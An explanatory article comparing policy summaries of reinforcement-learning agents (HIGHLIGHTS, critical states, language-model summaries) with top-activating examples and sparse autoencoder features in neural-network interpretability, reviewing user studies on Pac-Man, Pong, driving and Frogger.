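# Policy summaries and top-activating examples: two ways of explaining AI systems by selected examples

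## Explaining a network by showing selected examples

Policy summaries and top-activating examples both explain an AI system by showing people a few selected cases. A policy summary is a small set of situations or short clips showing what an agent does in them, meant to convey how it behaves overall. People who build game-playing agents and robots use these summaries to help others judge what an agent can do and how much to delegate to it. Top-activating examples, also called dataset exemplars, are the inputs in a dataset that produce the strongest response in one small part of a neural network. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of networks, use them to work out what that part of an image classifier or language model responds to.

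The methods belong to different fields but work alike. A program ranks many inputs by some score and picks out a handful, and a reader infers the rest from those. That inference can fail, and how badly depends a good deal on how the program ranked the inputs.

### An agent, its policy and its Q-values

An agent is a program that acts in an environment one step at a time. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the state of the game at each step includes Pac-Man's position in the maze, the positions of the ghosts, and the uneaten pellets. The agent chooses an action, which is one of at most four moves. The game then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward in points. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) uses a version in which a pellet earns 10 points and a power pellet earns 50. A power pellet also makes the ghosts edible for a while, and each ghost eaten earns 200 points.

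The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. It can fix a single action for each state or, as Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a probability. In a very small game, a person could read the whole policy as a table. A table for Ms. Pac-Man would be far too large, because two hundred pellets, each either eaten or not, allow up to 2^200 arrangements (roughly a 1 followed by 60 zeros), even without counting the ghosts' positions. Agents for complex games therefore often compute their actions with a neural network, and a person can learn very little about how the agent plays by reading the network's weights.

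A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following its policy from then on. Suppose Pac-Man stands at a junction with a ghost just to the left. The Q-values might be 100 for left, 850 for up and 900 for right, and an agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value goes right. In Q-learning, a standard training method, the agent starts with poor estimates and improves them by playing. After each move, the algorithm shifts its estimate for that action a little towards the reward from the move plus the highest Q-value in the new state.

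Some agents learn a policy directly and have no Q-values. For agents that have them, the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state is a simple measure of the state's importance, meaning how much the choice of action matters there. At the junction, the difference is 800 points. In an empty corridor where the two possible moves have Q-values of 905 and 900, it is only 5 points, so the choice matters very little.

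### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines numbers from the layer before, using weights learned in training, and outputs one number, its activation. A neuron with high activations only for pictures of dogs could be called a dog neuron. But many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they activate on several kinds of input with nothing obvious in common.

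One common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons are a list of 1,000 numbers, or a point in a 1,000-dimensional space. A concept may correspond to a direction in that space that involves many neurons, rather than to a single neuron. A feature is a direction that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A high-dimensional space has far more almost-perpendicular directions than axes, so features can outnumber neurons, though they interfere with each other somewhat.

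A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is the direction of one feature and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and large feature activations, and the second penalty pushes most activations to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any given token (a word or piece of a word).

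Researchers use SAEs because their features are often easier to describe than neurons. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, activates most strongly on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. SAEs are now widely used, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes. A neuron is part of the model, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that an SAE feature is a learned approximation of something in the model. So if a description of a feature fails, the description may be wrong, or the feature itself may be poor.

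### The scheme that both methods share

Both methods explain a function f that is too large to inspect. For an agent, f is the policy, which takes a state and returns an action. For a neuron or feature, f takes an input and returns an activation. The examples come from a source distribution, which is a set of agent runs or a dataset. A score ranks the inputs in this distribution, and a budget of k limits how many the reader sees. The score and the procedure for choosing examples together make up the selection rule. The reader uses the k examples to guess how f behaves as a whole, and a test compares this guess with f on inputs the reader has not seen.

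| | Policy summary | Neuron in an image classifier | SAE feature in a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function f | State → action | Image → activation | Token in its context → activation |
| Source distribution | Runs of the agent in a simulator | A dataset of images | A large body of text |
| Score | State importance, usually from Q-values | The activation | The activation |
| The k examples | Short clips around the top-ranked states | The images with the highest activations | The excerpts with the highest activations, sometimes mixed with weaker ones |
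| Reader | A person | A person or a captioning program | Usually a language model, which writes a description |
| Test | Predict the action in new states, or say which of two agents will do better | Check the description against other images | A language model uses the description to predict which new excerpts activate the feature |

The policy column follows *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019), which defines the problem as choosing k state-action pairs, given access to a simulator of the agent. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) covers both neurons and features by defining the thing to explain as any function that turns a network's input into a single number. A good explanation lets someone tell which inputs make that number high. The paper adds that the test inputs should not overlap with the ones used to produce the explanation,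 since otherwise a description could score well by fitting a few coincidences in those inputs.

When examples are chosen by a neuron's activation, the score is the function being explained, so the reader sees only its highest values. State importance, by contrast, depends on the gap between the best and worst moves, not on which move the agent makes, so a ranking by importance can include blunders as well as good play.

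The reader's part is the least understood. One person who watches Pac-Man run from a ghost might infer that it is trying to stay alive and work out what an agent with that goal would do elsewhere, while another might only learn to associate nearby ghosts with turning round. These readers will make different predictions about a state with two ghosts and one exit. Amir and colleagues treat predicting which kind of inference people will make as an open problem. Using a language model as the reader, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes, makes it practical to run the process on thousands of features. Most evaluations of SAE features now use this method, though the model must still generalise from a small sample.

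The source distribution also limits what a reader can learn. A neuron that responds to chest X-rays will seem to respond to something else if the collection contains only holiday photographs, because the program can only rank the images it has. Researchers use the term "interpretability illusion" for an explanation that is clear and convincing on the examples it was drawn from but fails on other inputs. The first case called this was a neuron in the language model BERT whose top examples suggested a different meaning in each dataset.

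### Representative and extreme examples

Selected examples can be representative, meaning typical of the whole, or extreme, meaning they have the highest value on some score. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes ways to choose representative examples, including clustering methods such as k-medoids, which sort a dataset into groups and return the real data point at the centre of each. Some methods add "criticisms", which are data points that the typical examples represent badly. For an agent, the simplest approach is to cut clips at random from its play, so that common situations appear often.

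Most methods said to show representative behaviour pick extremes. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, present "representative examples from the top 20 text inputs" for each feature. The examples may well be representative of the top 20, but those can be a small share of the cases where the feature is active. If a feature activates on 1,000 tokens in a sample of 10 million, the top 20 are 2% of those tokens, and the other 980 could be about something else. *CoSy* (2024), a work on evaluating neuron descriptions, similarly criticises the use of the strongest examples for images because they reflect only the far tail of the distribution.

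Still, there are good reasons to choose extreme examples. A random sample of 20 of those 10 million tokens would have about a 0.2% chance of including at least one that activates the feature. Templeton and colleagues also argue that the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. For agents, Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car. A summary that shows only uninterrupted highway driving would accurately represent most of the car's time on the road, but it wouldn't show a viewer what the car does when another car cuts in.

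Many researchers now compromise by selecting examples in more than one way. For policy summaries, Amir and colleagues suggest considering how important states are, how likely the agent is to meet them, and how well they cover the different kinds of state. For SAE features, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the range of nonzero activations. But in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues warn that sampling evenly across the range can give descriptions too broad to mean much, though top examples alone tend to give ones that are too narrow.

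An agent has one policy to summarize, but an SAE can have millions of features, so someone must also choose which features to show. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their opening examples for their straightforward interpretations, and that these features are not typical of the rest.

### Precision and sensitivity

A description of a feature can be wrong in two ways: the feature activates where the description does not fit, or fails to activate where it does. Precision is the share of the inputs that activate a feature that fit its description. Sensitivity is the share of the inputs fitting the description that do activate the feature. Suppose someone describes a neuron as detecting dogs and checks it on 1,000 pictures:

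| | Neuron active | Neuron not active |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in the picture | 40 | 60 |
| No dog in the picture | 10 | 890 |

The neuron is active on 50 pictures, 40 of which contain a dog, so precision is 80%. It is active on 40 of the 100 pictures with dogs, so sensitivity is 40%. The label "dog neuron" therefore describes what activates the neuron fairly well but doesn't reliably predict whether it will respond to a new picture of a dog.

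Top-activating examples are only the strongest cases in the left-hand column. A reader can use them to estimate precision, though the estimate will probably be too high, and they give no information about the 60 dogs that the neuron missed. Tian and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a feature whose examples are all harmful requests may still be inactive on many other harmful requests, and a reader could not discover this from the examples.

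Precision alone also favors descriptions that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has a precision of 100%, the same as the correct description, "pet", but a sensitivity of 50%, because only three of the six animals are pets. The description "dog" is too narrow, with a sensitivity of 100% and a precision of 67%.

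The names of these measures vary between papers. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation as the thing to predict, so their "recall" is precision as defined here, and their "precision" is sensitivity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses the words the same way. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for what is called precision here.

The same distinction applies to a viewer's beliefs about an agent. Suppose a viewer concludes from a few clips that Pac-Man turns round when a ghost comes close. Precision is the share of its turns that happen near a ghost, and sensitivity is the share of close encounters in which it turns. Sensitivity usually matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the agent.

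### What a system does and what a part responds to

A policy summary shows what the whole system does, while top-activating examples show what one internal part responds to. Amir and colleagues state that their approach conveys how an agent behaves in various scenarios, not its underlying decision-making model. A clip of Pac-Man turning right at the junction shows that the agent turns right there, but not whether the ghost influenced the turn, since an agent that always prefers the right-hand corridor would produce the same clip.

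Top-activating examples have the reverse limitation. If a neuron inside the agent activates whenever a ghost is near, information about ghosts has reached that point in the network, but the agent may not use it. To find out, researchers force the activation up or down and see whether the output changes. Templeton and colleagues therefore require separate evidence that a feature influences behaviour, beyond a good match between its description and its examples. Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues mention one that makes a language model produce words to do with reputation, although the inputs that activate it follow no simple pattern.

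The gap matters most when a feature's description sounds alarming. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and deception, but cautioned against reading too much into their existence, because a model can represent the idea of a lie without lying.

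## Pac-Man agents summarised by their most important moments

Amir and Amir point out that simply letting people watch an agent play is a poor way to show them how it plays, because much of what it does is dull and viewers may stop paying attention before anything important happens. Their algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, makes a short video of the moments when the choice of action matters most. They compare it to the tapes that sports scouts use to judge players, though those tend to show only successes.

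### How the algorithm chooses clips

HIGHLIGHTS scores each state s by its importance, the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values over the possible actions a:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The formula comes from research in which one agent advises another and must decide when advice is worth giving. In Ms. Pac-Man, the formula's score is high when a ghost is very close, or when Pac-Man has a chance to eat a power pellet or a ghost.

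The program runs the agent through simulated games and keeps a list of up to k important states. Until the list is full, any state can be added. After that, a new state replaces the least important one on the list only if it is more important. A single state would mean little to a viewer, so the program saves a clip around each one. In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 games per summary and set k to 5. Each clip had 40 states: 29 before the important one, the important state itself and 10 after it.

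The states just after an important one are often important too, so the list could fill up with near-copies of one scene. To prevent this, the program waits for a set number of states, 50 in the experiments, before it considers another. This can make it miss a more important state. Suppose a chase begins with a state of importance 7, high enough for the list, and the narrowest escape comes 15 states later with an importance of 12. The program will skip the escape, and the clip will end five states before it. An offline version, which Amir and Amir say would be easy to make, could avoid this by ranking all the states first. They chose to build the list during play because it takes less time and memory.

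To see how the list changes, suppose k is 2 and the agent meets four states, far enough apart that the gap doesn't matter: an empty corner with an importance of 4, a ghost with 9, a power pellet with 6 and another ghost with 10. The last column shows HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant that aims for more diverse clips.

| State met | Importance | List in HIGHLIGHTS | List in HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|---|
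| Corner | 4 | Corner (4) | Corner (4) |
| Ghost | 9 | Corner (4), ghost (9) | Corner (4), ghost (9) |
| Power pellet | 6 | Power pellet (6), ghost (9) | Power pellet (6), ghost (9) |
| Another ghost | 10 | Ghost (9), ghost (10) | Power pellet (6), ghost (10) |

The plain version compares the new state with the least important one on the list. The power pellet therefore replaces the corner, the second ghost replaces the power pellet, and the viewer ends up with two ghost scenes. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new state with the most similar one on the list. The second ghost scene is most like the first, so it replaces the first, and the power pellet stays.

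This outcome depends on how the program measures similarity. The example assumes that the power pellet is away from the ghosts, so its scene is more like the corner than the ghost. If there were ghosts around the pellet, the program would compare the pellet's 6 with the first ghost's 9 and reject the pellet scene, and the final summary would show the corner and the second ghost. Amir and Amir assume that a suitable measure exists, such as the distance between states described as lists of numbers.

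### Choosing the better of two agents

To find out whether these summaries help people, Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. The weakest had 200 games of training and averaged 2,262 points, the middle one had 400 games and averaged 2,732, and the strongest had 2,000 games and averaged 3,826. Participants saw summaries of two agents side by side, without the scores, and chose the agent they would like to play on their behalf. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

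The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler methods, using 40 participants recruited online. One method showed the first five clips of the agent's play, which is like watching from the start until time runs out. The other showed five clips from random points. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents with each of the three methods, making nine choices.

People chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct choice under two methods, was 12.09 against the first clips and 2.38 against the random ones. If people were right half the time with the other method, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean they were right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, and 12.09 would mean about 92%.

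The advantage over the first clips was significant for every pair of agents, but the advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair of the middle and strongest agents. The weakest and middle agents are only 470 points apart on average, so they are hard to tell apart with any summary. The weakest and strongest are 1,564 points apart, and people can usually see the difference even from random clips. Random clips are therefore a fairly strong baseline, and much of the main result is due to the first clips being so poor.

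With the first clips, participants did worst at comparing the strongest and weakest agents, which should have been the easiest pair. Many thought the strongest agent was taking too many risks, and one predicted that its risky turns would make it lose before the weakest agent did. Amir and Amir suggest that the strongest agent took more risks early on. It could also lead ghosts along, eat a power pellet and then eat the ghosts. The HIGHLIGHTS summary and some of the random ones showed this, but the first clips didn't.

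In the second experiment, 48 people compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. Both versions beat the random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 for HIGHLIGHTS and 5.15 for HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, and this time the advantage held across all three pairs of agents. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only on the hardest pair, the weakest and middle agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2.

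People did worse with plain HIGHLIGHTS on that pair than in the first experiment, which might have inflated the gain, but the gain remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the HIGHLIGHTS data from both experiments. The result on this pair may also depend on a few scenes that happened to be in two videos. In their explanations, many participants mentioned that the weakest agent's summary showed a ghost catching Pac-Man, or that the middle agent's showed Pac-Man eating ghosts. Every participant apparently saw the same HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, while the random clips varied.

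A follow-up with different agents makes the overall finding more convincing. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained neural networks to play from the pixels on the screen, whereas the agents in the 2018 experiments computed Q-values from just seven features of the game. The new agents were also trained with different rewards: one had the normal rewards, one received rewards only for eating power pellets, and one lost 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Among 133 participants, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better than those who saw randomly sampled clips at choosing the higher-scoring agent and at identifying the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy.

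Huber and colleagues also tried adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's decision. The maps made no significant difference and mattered less than the choice of clips. Most participants didn't mention using them. One participant wondered whether it was better for an agent to look around the whole board or focus on a small area.

### Confidence and accuracy

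Amir and Amir also asked participants how confident they were in each choice, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the middle and strongest agents were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. For one of the other pairs, they were more confident with random clips, but no more accurate. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved accuracy over random clips without increasing confidence.

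Amir and Amir's proposed explanation is that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it leaves out. Neither experiment tested this directly, but it is plausible. Someone who has watched five clips of Pac-Man escaping from ghosts can't tell whether the agent ever wanders into a dead end. So asking users whether a summary was sufficient is a poor way to check it.

One remedy is to let viewers choose what behaviour to see, and Amir and Amir planned tools for this. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) later built one, *ASQ-IT*, in which a viewer can request, for example, clips of a car moving from the top lane to the bottom one. They found that people with some knowledge of AI debugged agents better with it than with a fixed summary.

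### Limits of the importance score

HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it inherits the agent's mistakes. An agent that has not learned that ghosts are dangerous may give all its moves about the same Q-value when a ghost is next to it. The state then gets a low importance score and is left out of the summary, even though viewers should see it. This may be one reason why participants in the first experiment significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for the strongest agent. Amir and Amir also offer a simpler reason, that weak agents have few skills to show. They suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, so that a summary doesn't depend entirely on the Q-values of the agent it describes.

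The score also depends on the number of possible actions. In a maze with at most four moves, the worst move is often one the agent might plausibly choose. A self-driving car can always swerve into the barrier, so the gap between its best and worst actions may be large even on uneventful stretches of road. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) uses a version of HIGHLIGHTS that instead takes the difference between the highest and second-highest Q-values. This ignores absurd actions, but it can also give low scores to dangerous situations that have two good ways out. At the junction described earlier, where going right is worth 900 and going up 850, the score drops from 800 to 50.

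Both versions also leave out how often a state occurs. The viewer can't tell whether a clip of a ghost catching Pac-Man comes from one game in 50 or is typical of all of them. A stronger agent that gets caught less often could produce the same clip. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes based their choice on a single event like this, and recommend telling viewers how likely the states in a summary are. Amitai and Amir note that independent summaries of two good agents can also look alike, because the same states may be most important for both agents, and both may act the same way in those states while differing elsewhere.

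The experiments were a fairly easy test, since a person can pick the better of two agents without knowing what either would do in a particular situation. As further tests, Amir and Amir name predicting an agent's actions and working with it on a task.

### Summaries written by a language model

Viewers of a HIGHLIGHTS summary have to work out for themselves what the clips have in common. A language model can do some of this work, as it already does when it describes features inside networks. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo read a log of an agent's games and describe how the agent behaves. Ofra Amir is also one of the two creators of HIGHLIGHTS.

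Most of the agents act in MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In one of these, Unlock, the agent must pick up a key and open a door within 70 steps. A rule-based program turns everything the agent observes and does into text, for example that a locked door is ahead, a key is to the left, and the agent turns left. The log of 50 games then goes into a prompt with a description of the task and a list of things to look for, including recurring patterns, inefficient behaviour and how far the agent can see.

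The language model writes ten summaries, and a second model turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages these lists and chooses the summary whose list is fifth closest to the average. Summaries very close to the average tend to be general, while those far from it contain details that apply only to particular situations.

An expanded version, *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), adds two agents from Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft, for a total of nine. When a log is too long for the language model to read at once, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.

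Unlike HIGHLIGHTS, this method draws on ordinary play as well as the most important moments, so a summary can distinguish what an agent does consistently from what it does occasionally. However, HIGHLIGHTS selects what to include with a one-line formula that anyone can inspect, while the selection here depends on the prompt and on a language model that is itself hard to inspect.

Admoni and colleagues first compared the summaries with ones written by experts. Graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote summaries from similar instructions. The researchers split all the summaries into points. Averaged over eight agents, the language model's summaries covered 84% of the experts' points, and the experts agreed with 84% of the language model's points, with partial matches counting as half. For example, all the experts rejected the claim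 that an agent frequently checks for walls in its path. These are good results, but the experts had seen only short videos, so their agreement shows only that a statement fits those videos, not all 50 games.

The comparison with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV involved 192 people and three agents from Unlock. One agent had a wide view and opened the door in 93% of games, another could see only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%, and the third acted at random and never succeeded. In the first part, participants watched a two-minute video of one agent, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of that agent. In the second part, each participant received either written or video summaries, one for each agent, and had to match each summary to one of three 20-second videos of different agents.

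Participants clearly preferred the text summaries. They rated them higher on all eight scales, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% thought they were better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. But the text did not significantly improve participants' ability to identify the agent. They did better than guessing with both kinds of summary, and one kind did slightly better for two agents while the other did slightly better for the third. With fewer than 200 people split between the two kinds, the study could have missed a moderate difference, but it found no sign of an advantage as strong as the preference.

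Confidence again did not match accuracy. For the agent with the 3 × 3 view, people who read the text were significantly more confident in their answers than people who watched the video, but not significantly more accurate.

Some participants liked the text because it explained why an agent acted as it did. One said that the agent sometimes seemed to turn at random and that the summary gave the reason. But the language model had seen only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, and nothing from inside the agent's network. Any reason in the summary is therefore a guess from behaviour, like one a viewer makes from clips, though it reads more like an established fact. Admoni (2026) acknowledges in her doctoral abstract, *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, that the more abstract and fluent such explanations become, the harder it is to tell whether they are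 faithful to what the agent does.

The one summary printed in full in the 2025 version contains mistakes. It describes the Unlock agent with the wide view and gives the number of games as 70, although the log contained 50. In the prompt, 70 was the maximum number of steps in a game. The summary also attributes some of the agent's behaviour to a limited range of vision and recommends expanding it, although this agent could see everything in front of it. The language model may have come up with this limit because the prompt included an instruction to work out the agent's field of vision.

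## Pong, driving and Frogger: what viewers conclude about situations they were not shown

A robot will mostly meet situations that no summary included, so someone who supervises it needs to know more than whether it is better than another robot. The supervisor has to extrapolate from a few examples, and several experiments have tested how people do this.

### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, argue that users don't need to know what a robot would do in every state. In most states the outcome is much the same whatever it does, so they propose showing only the "critical states", where the action really matters. A state s is critical if

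max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

Here the mean covers all possible actions, and t is a threshold the researchers choose. The left-hand side estimates how much the agent would lose by acting at random instead of taking its best action.

HIGHLIGHTS, the method from the Pac-Man experiments, compares the best action with the worst, so the two rules can rank the same states differently:

| Q-values of the four actions | Max − min | Max − mean |
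|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 9, 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 4 = 6 |

HIGHLIGHTS would pick the state in the top row, where three actions are good and one is terrible, while the critical-state rule would pick the state below it, where only one action is good.

Using the mean also reduces the influence of absurd actions. In their driving experiment, Huang and colleagues divided the range of steering movements into 200 actions. If 199 were worth 10 and the one that sent the car into a barrier were worth 0, HIGHLIGHTS would give the state a score of 10, but the critical-state score would be only 0.05. At the Pac-Man junction described earlier, the critical-state score is about 283, compared with 800 for HIGHLIGHTS.

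Huang and colleagues trained their driving agents with a method that rewards varied behaviour as well as success. An agent trained this way acts almost at random where the choice hardly matters and consistently where it does. A critical state can therefore also be defined as one where the agent's choice of action is far from random. The researchers found the definition based on Q-values more reliable.

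Critical states are meant to help viewers decide whether to use a robot at all and when to take control from it. Suppose a self-driving car's critical states include red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. One person may refuse to ride in the car because stopping at an empty crosswalk clearly isn't critical. Another may accept the ride but watch for people crossing elsewhere, because the critical states included no such scene.

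The more cautious passenger has drawn a conclusion from a situation missing from the summary, which is much harder than spotting a mistake. She has to think of the situation herself, then decide whether it is missing because the car doesn't treat it as critical or because the summary had no room for it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach puts a considerable burden on users, who must know the task well and generalise correctly from the states they see.

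### Wrong actions and missing states in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to different errors in a set of critical states. They used Pong, a game in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball, and built the sets by hand so that each contained at most one type of error. The 72 participants were in six groups. One group saw a correct set, another saw a set in which the paddle made a wrong move, and a third saw a set without any state in which the paddle had to move up quickly to reach the ball. Two more groups saw sets with states that weren't critical. The last group saw no states and learned only that the policy won 95% of its games.

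Compared with the group that saw the correct set, people who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less, were less willing to use it and were more likely to think it needed help. All three differences were highly significant. The missing state had no clear effect on any of these ratings.

Participants also said whether they would take control in six test positions, two of which were critical. Those whose sets had missing or superfluous states tended to take control more often in the critical positions, but this trend was not significant (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

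Huang and colleagues suggest that people assumed the policy could handle the missing case because Pong is so simple. Alternatively, participants may not have noticed that anything was missing. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right, but either would be a problem for a user who treats gaps in a summary as a warning.

Seeing a correct set only partly reassured people. Almost half of that group still chose to take control in a critical position much like one they had seen the policy handle well.

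### Two driving policies

The larger question was whether critical states would help people compare two driving policies. Both steered a car along a highway past slower traffic. The better one had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once every 700 steps, while the other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed about once every 640. Some crashes were unavoidable because the policies could only steer. The difference in crash rates was small, but the weaker policy failed in a few simple situations that the better one had learned to handle.

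For each policy, the program recorded 10,000 steps of driving and kept the most critical 10%. Many of these 1,000 states were nearly the same, so it sorted them into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. It measured similarity by the activations in the last hidden layer of the policy's network, the layer just before the output, so this summary of behaviour relied on the network's internals.

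HIGHLIGHTS-DIV also needs a measure of similarity. A network's own activations are convenient for this, but using them could hide a failure. If the network had never learned to distinguish a stopped car from a slow one, it might represent both in the same way. The two scenes would then probably fall into one cluster, and the viewer would see only one of them.

Each of the 60 participants saw the critical states of both policies, random states from both, or a one-minute drive by each. Their ratings gave only weak evidence that seeing critical states helps people recognise the better policy. People who saw them tended to favour the better policy on all five questions, while those who saw random states rated the two about equally. However, the effect on trust was not significant (p = 0.1), nor were the follow-up comparisons. The only significant result was that people agreed more with the better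 policy about which states were critical.

The evidence was stronger when participants said how likely they would be to take control in seven critical test scenes. Those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction.

People who saw critical states were also less likely than the others to take control from either policy. Huang and colleagues present the increase in trust as a benefit, but it isn't obvious that people should have trusted the weaker policy more. The result also comes from one pair of policies and one set of ten states for each. Two of the weaker policy's states were clearly not critical, and its scenes were simpler on average, which may have helped people tell that it was the weaker one.

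Those superfluous scenes came from errors in the policy's own Q-values. Such errors are a weakness in HIGHLIGHTS because they can push important moments out of the summary. Here they could help, because a viewer who sees a car treat a harmless scene as critical finds out something the policy has failed to learn. Huang and colleagues leave open what to do about a policy that performs very well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that people shouldn't trust it, because it will probably fail in situations unlike those in its training.

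### What people infer from one side of a choice

An earlier driving study gives more direct evidence that omissions mislead people. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, showed people how a simulated car behaved in several traffic situations. The participants then chose from four options the path the car would take in new situations.

In each type of situation, the car had two main strategies. To merge into a lane with another car in it, for example, it could speed up and go in front or slow down and go behind. It sometimes did one and sometimes the other, because the better choice depended on the other car's position and speed.

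People generally did well on strategies they had seen. But they did worse on a strategy if they had seen only its opposite than if they had seen neither. Someone who had watched the car cut in front of another tended to assume that it would always do so. The scoring penalized confident mistakes more heavily, so these viewers may have been surer of their wrong answers as well as wrong more often.

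Showing more examples didn't help in itself. The correlation between the number of examples and the scores was only 0.03. Huang, Held and colleagues then counted only the examples of the strategy being tested, and gave a negative count to people who had seen only the opposite one. The correlation rose to 0.83, which is very high, but they devised this measure after noticing the pattern in the same data.

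In a follow-up experiment, the selected examples covered all the car's strategies. People did best when the examples were also chosen using a model of how viewers learn. They did better than people who saw the car in random situations, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons). Coverage alone did not significantly improve results compared with random situations.

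These results make omissions in policy summaries more worrying, because viewers may assume a missing scene would go like the most similar one they saw, rather than remain uncertain about it. The corresponding problem for features inside networks is sensitivity.

### Three Frogger agents and eleven ways to choose clips

A selection rule can also give people the right idea about one aspect of an agent and the wrong idea about another. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) tested this in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* using the game Frogger. In the game, a frog must cross a busy road, then jump between floating logs to cross a river, and it scores when it reaches a lilypad on the far side.

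They trained three agents to have different strengths and weaknesses:

- The optimized agent saw cars at a moderate distance and played well, reaching level 4.6 on average.
- The high-vision agent saw cars from far away, which made it overcautious. Few cars hit it, but it often ran out of moves, and it reached level 2 on average.
- The fear-water agent received a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, compared with 200 for the others. It learned never to jump onto a log and so never got past level 1.

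Six of the eleven selection methods each used a single rule to pick the agent's best or worst moments, its most or least frequent situations, or the situations in which its choice of action was most or least predictable. A best moment was a state with an estimated value at least as high as that of any state that could follow it, and a worst moment was the reverse. Three methods combined opposites, such as two best and two worst moments. One method showed a clip of each of the six types, and another showed a single sequence leading from a bad moment to a good one.

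The analysis included 77 participants. Each saw summaries from six of the methods, always with the three agents side by side. They marked the regions of the game where each agent spent most time and where it needed more practice. Sequeira and Gervasio compared the answers with the share of time that the agent really spent in each region and the number of times it died there. Their measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are the same and 1 when they are as different as possible. These are some of the results:

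| Clips shown | Optimized: time | Optimized: practice | High-vision: time | High-vision: practice | Fear-water: time | Fear-water: practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Worst moments | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Frequent situations | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
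| One clip of each type | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.61 |

People who watched the fear-water agent's worst moments judged almost perfectly where it spent its time (0.03), but their answers about where it needed practice were far from the record of its deaths (0.80). Those who watched the high-vision agent's worst moments were nearly right about where it needed practice (0.08) but mostly wrong about where it spent its time (0.60).

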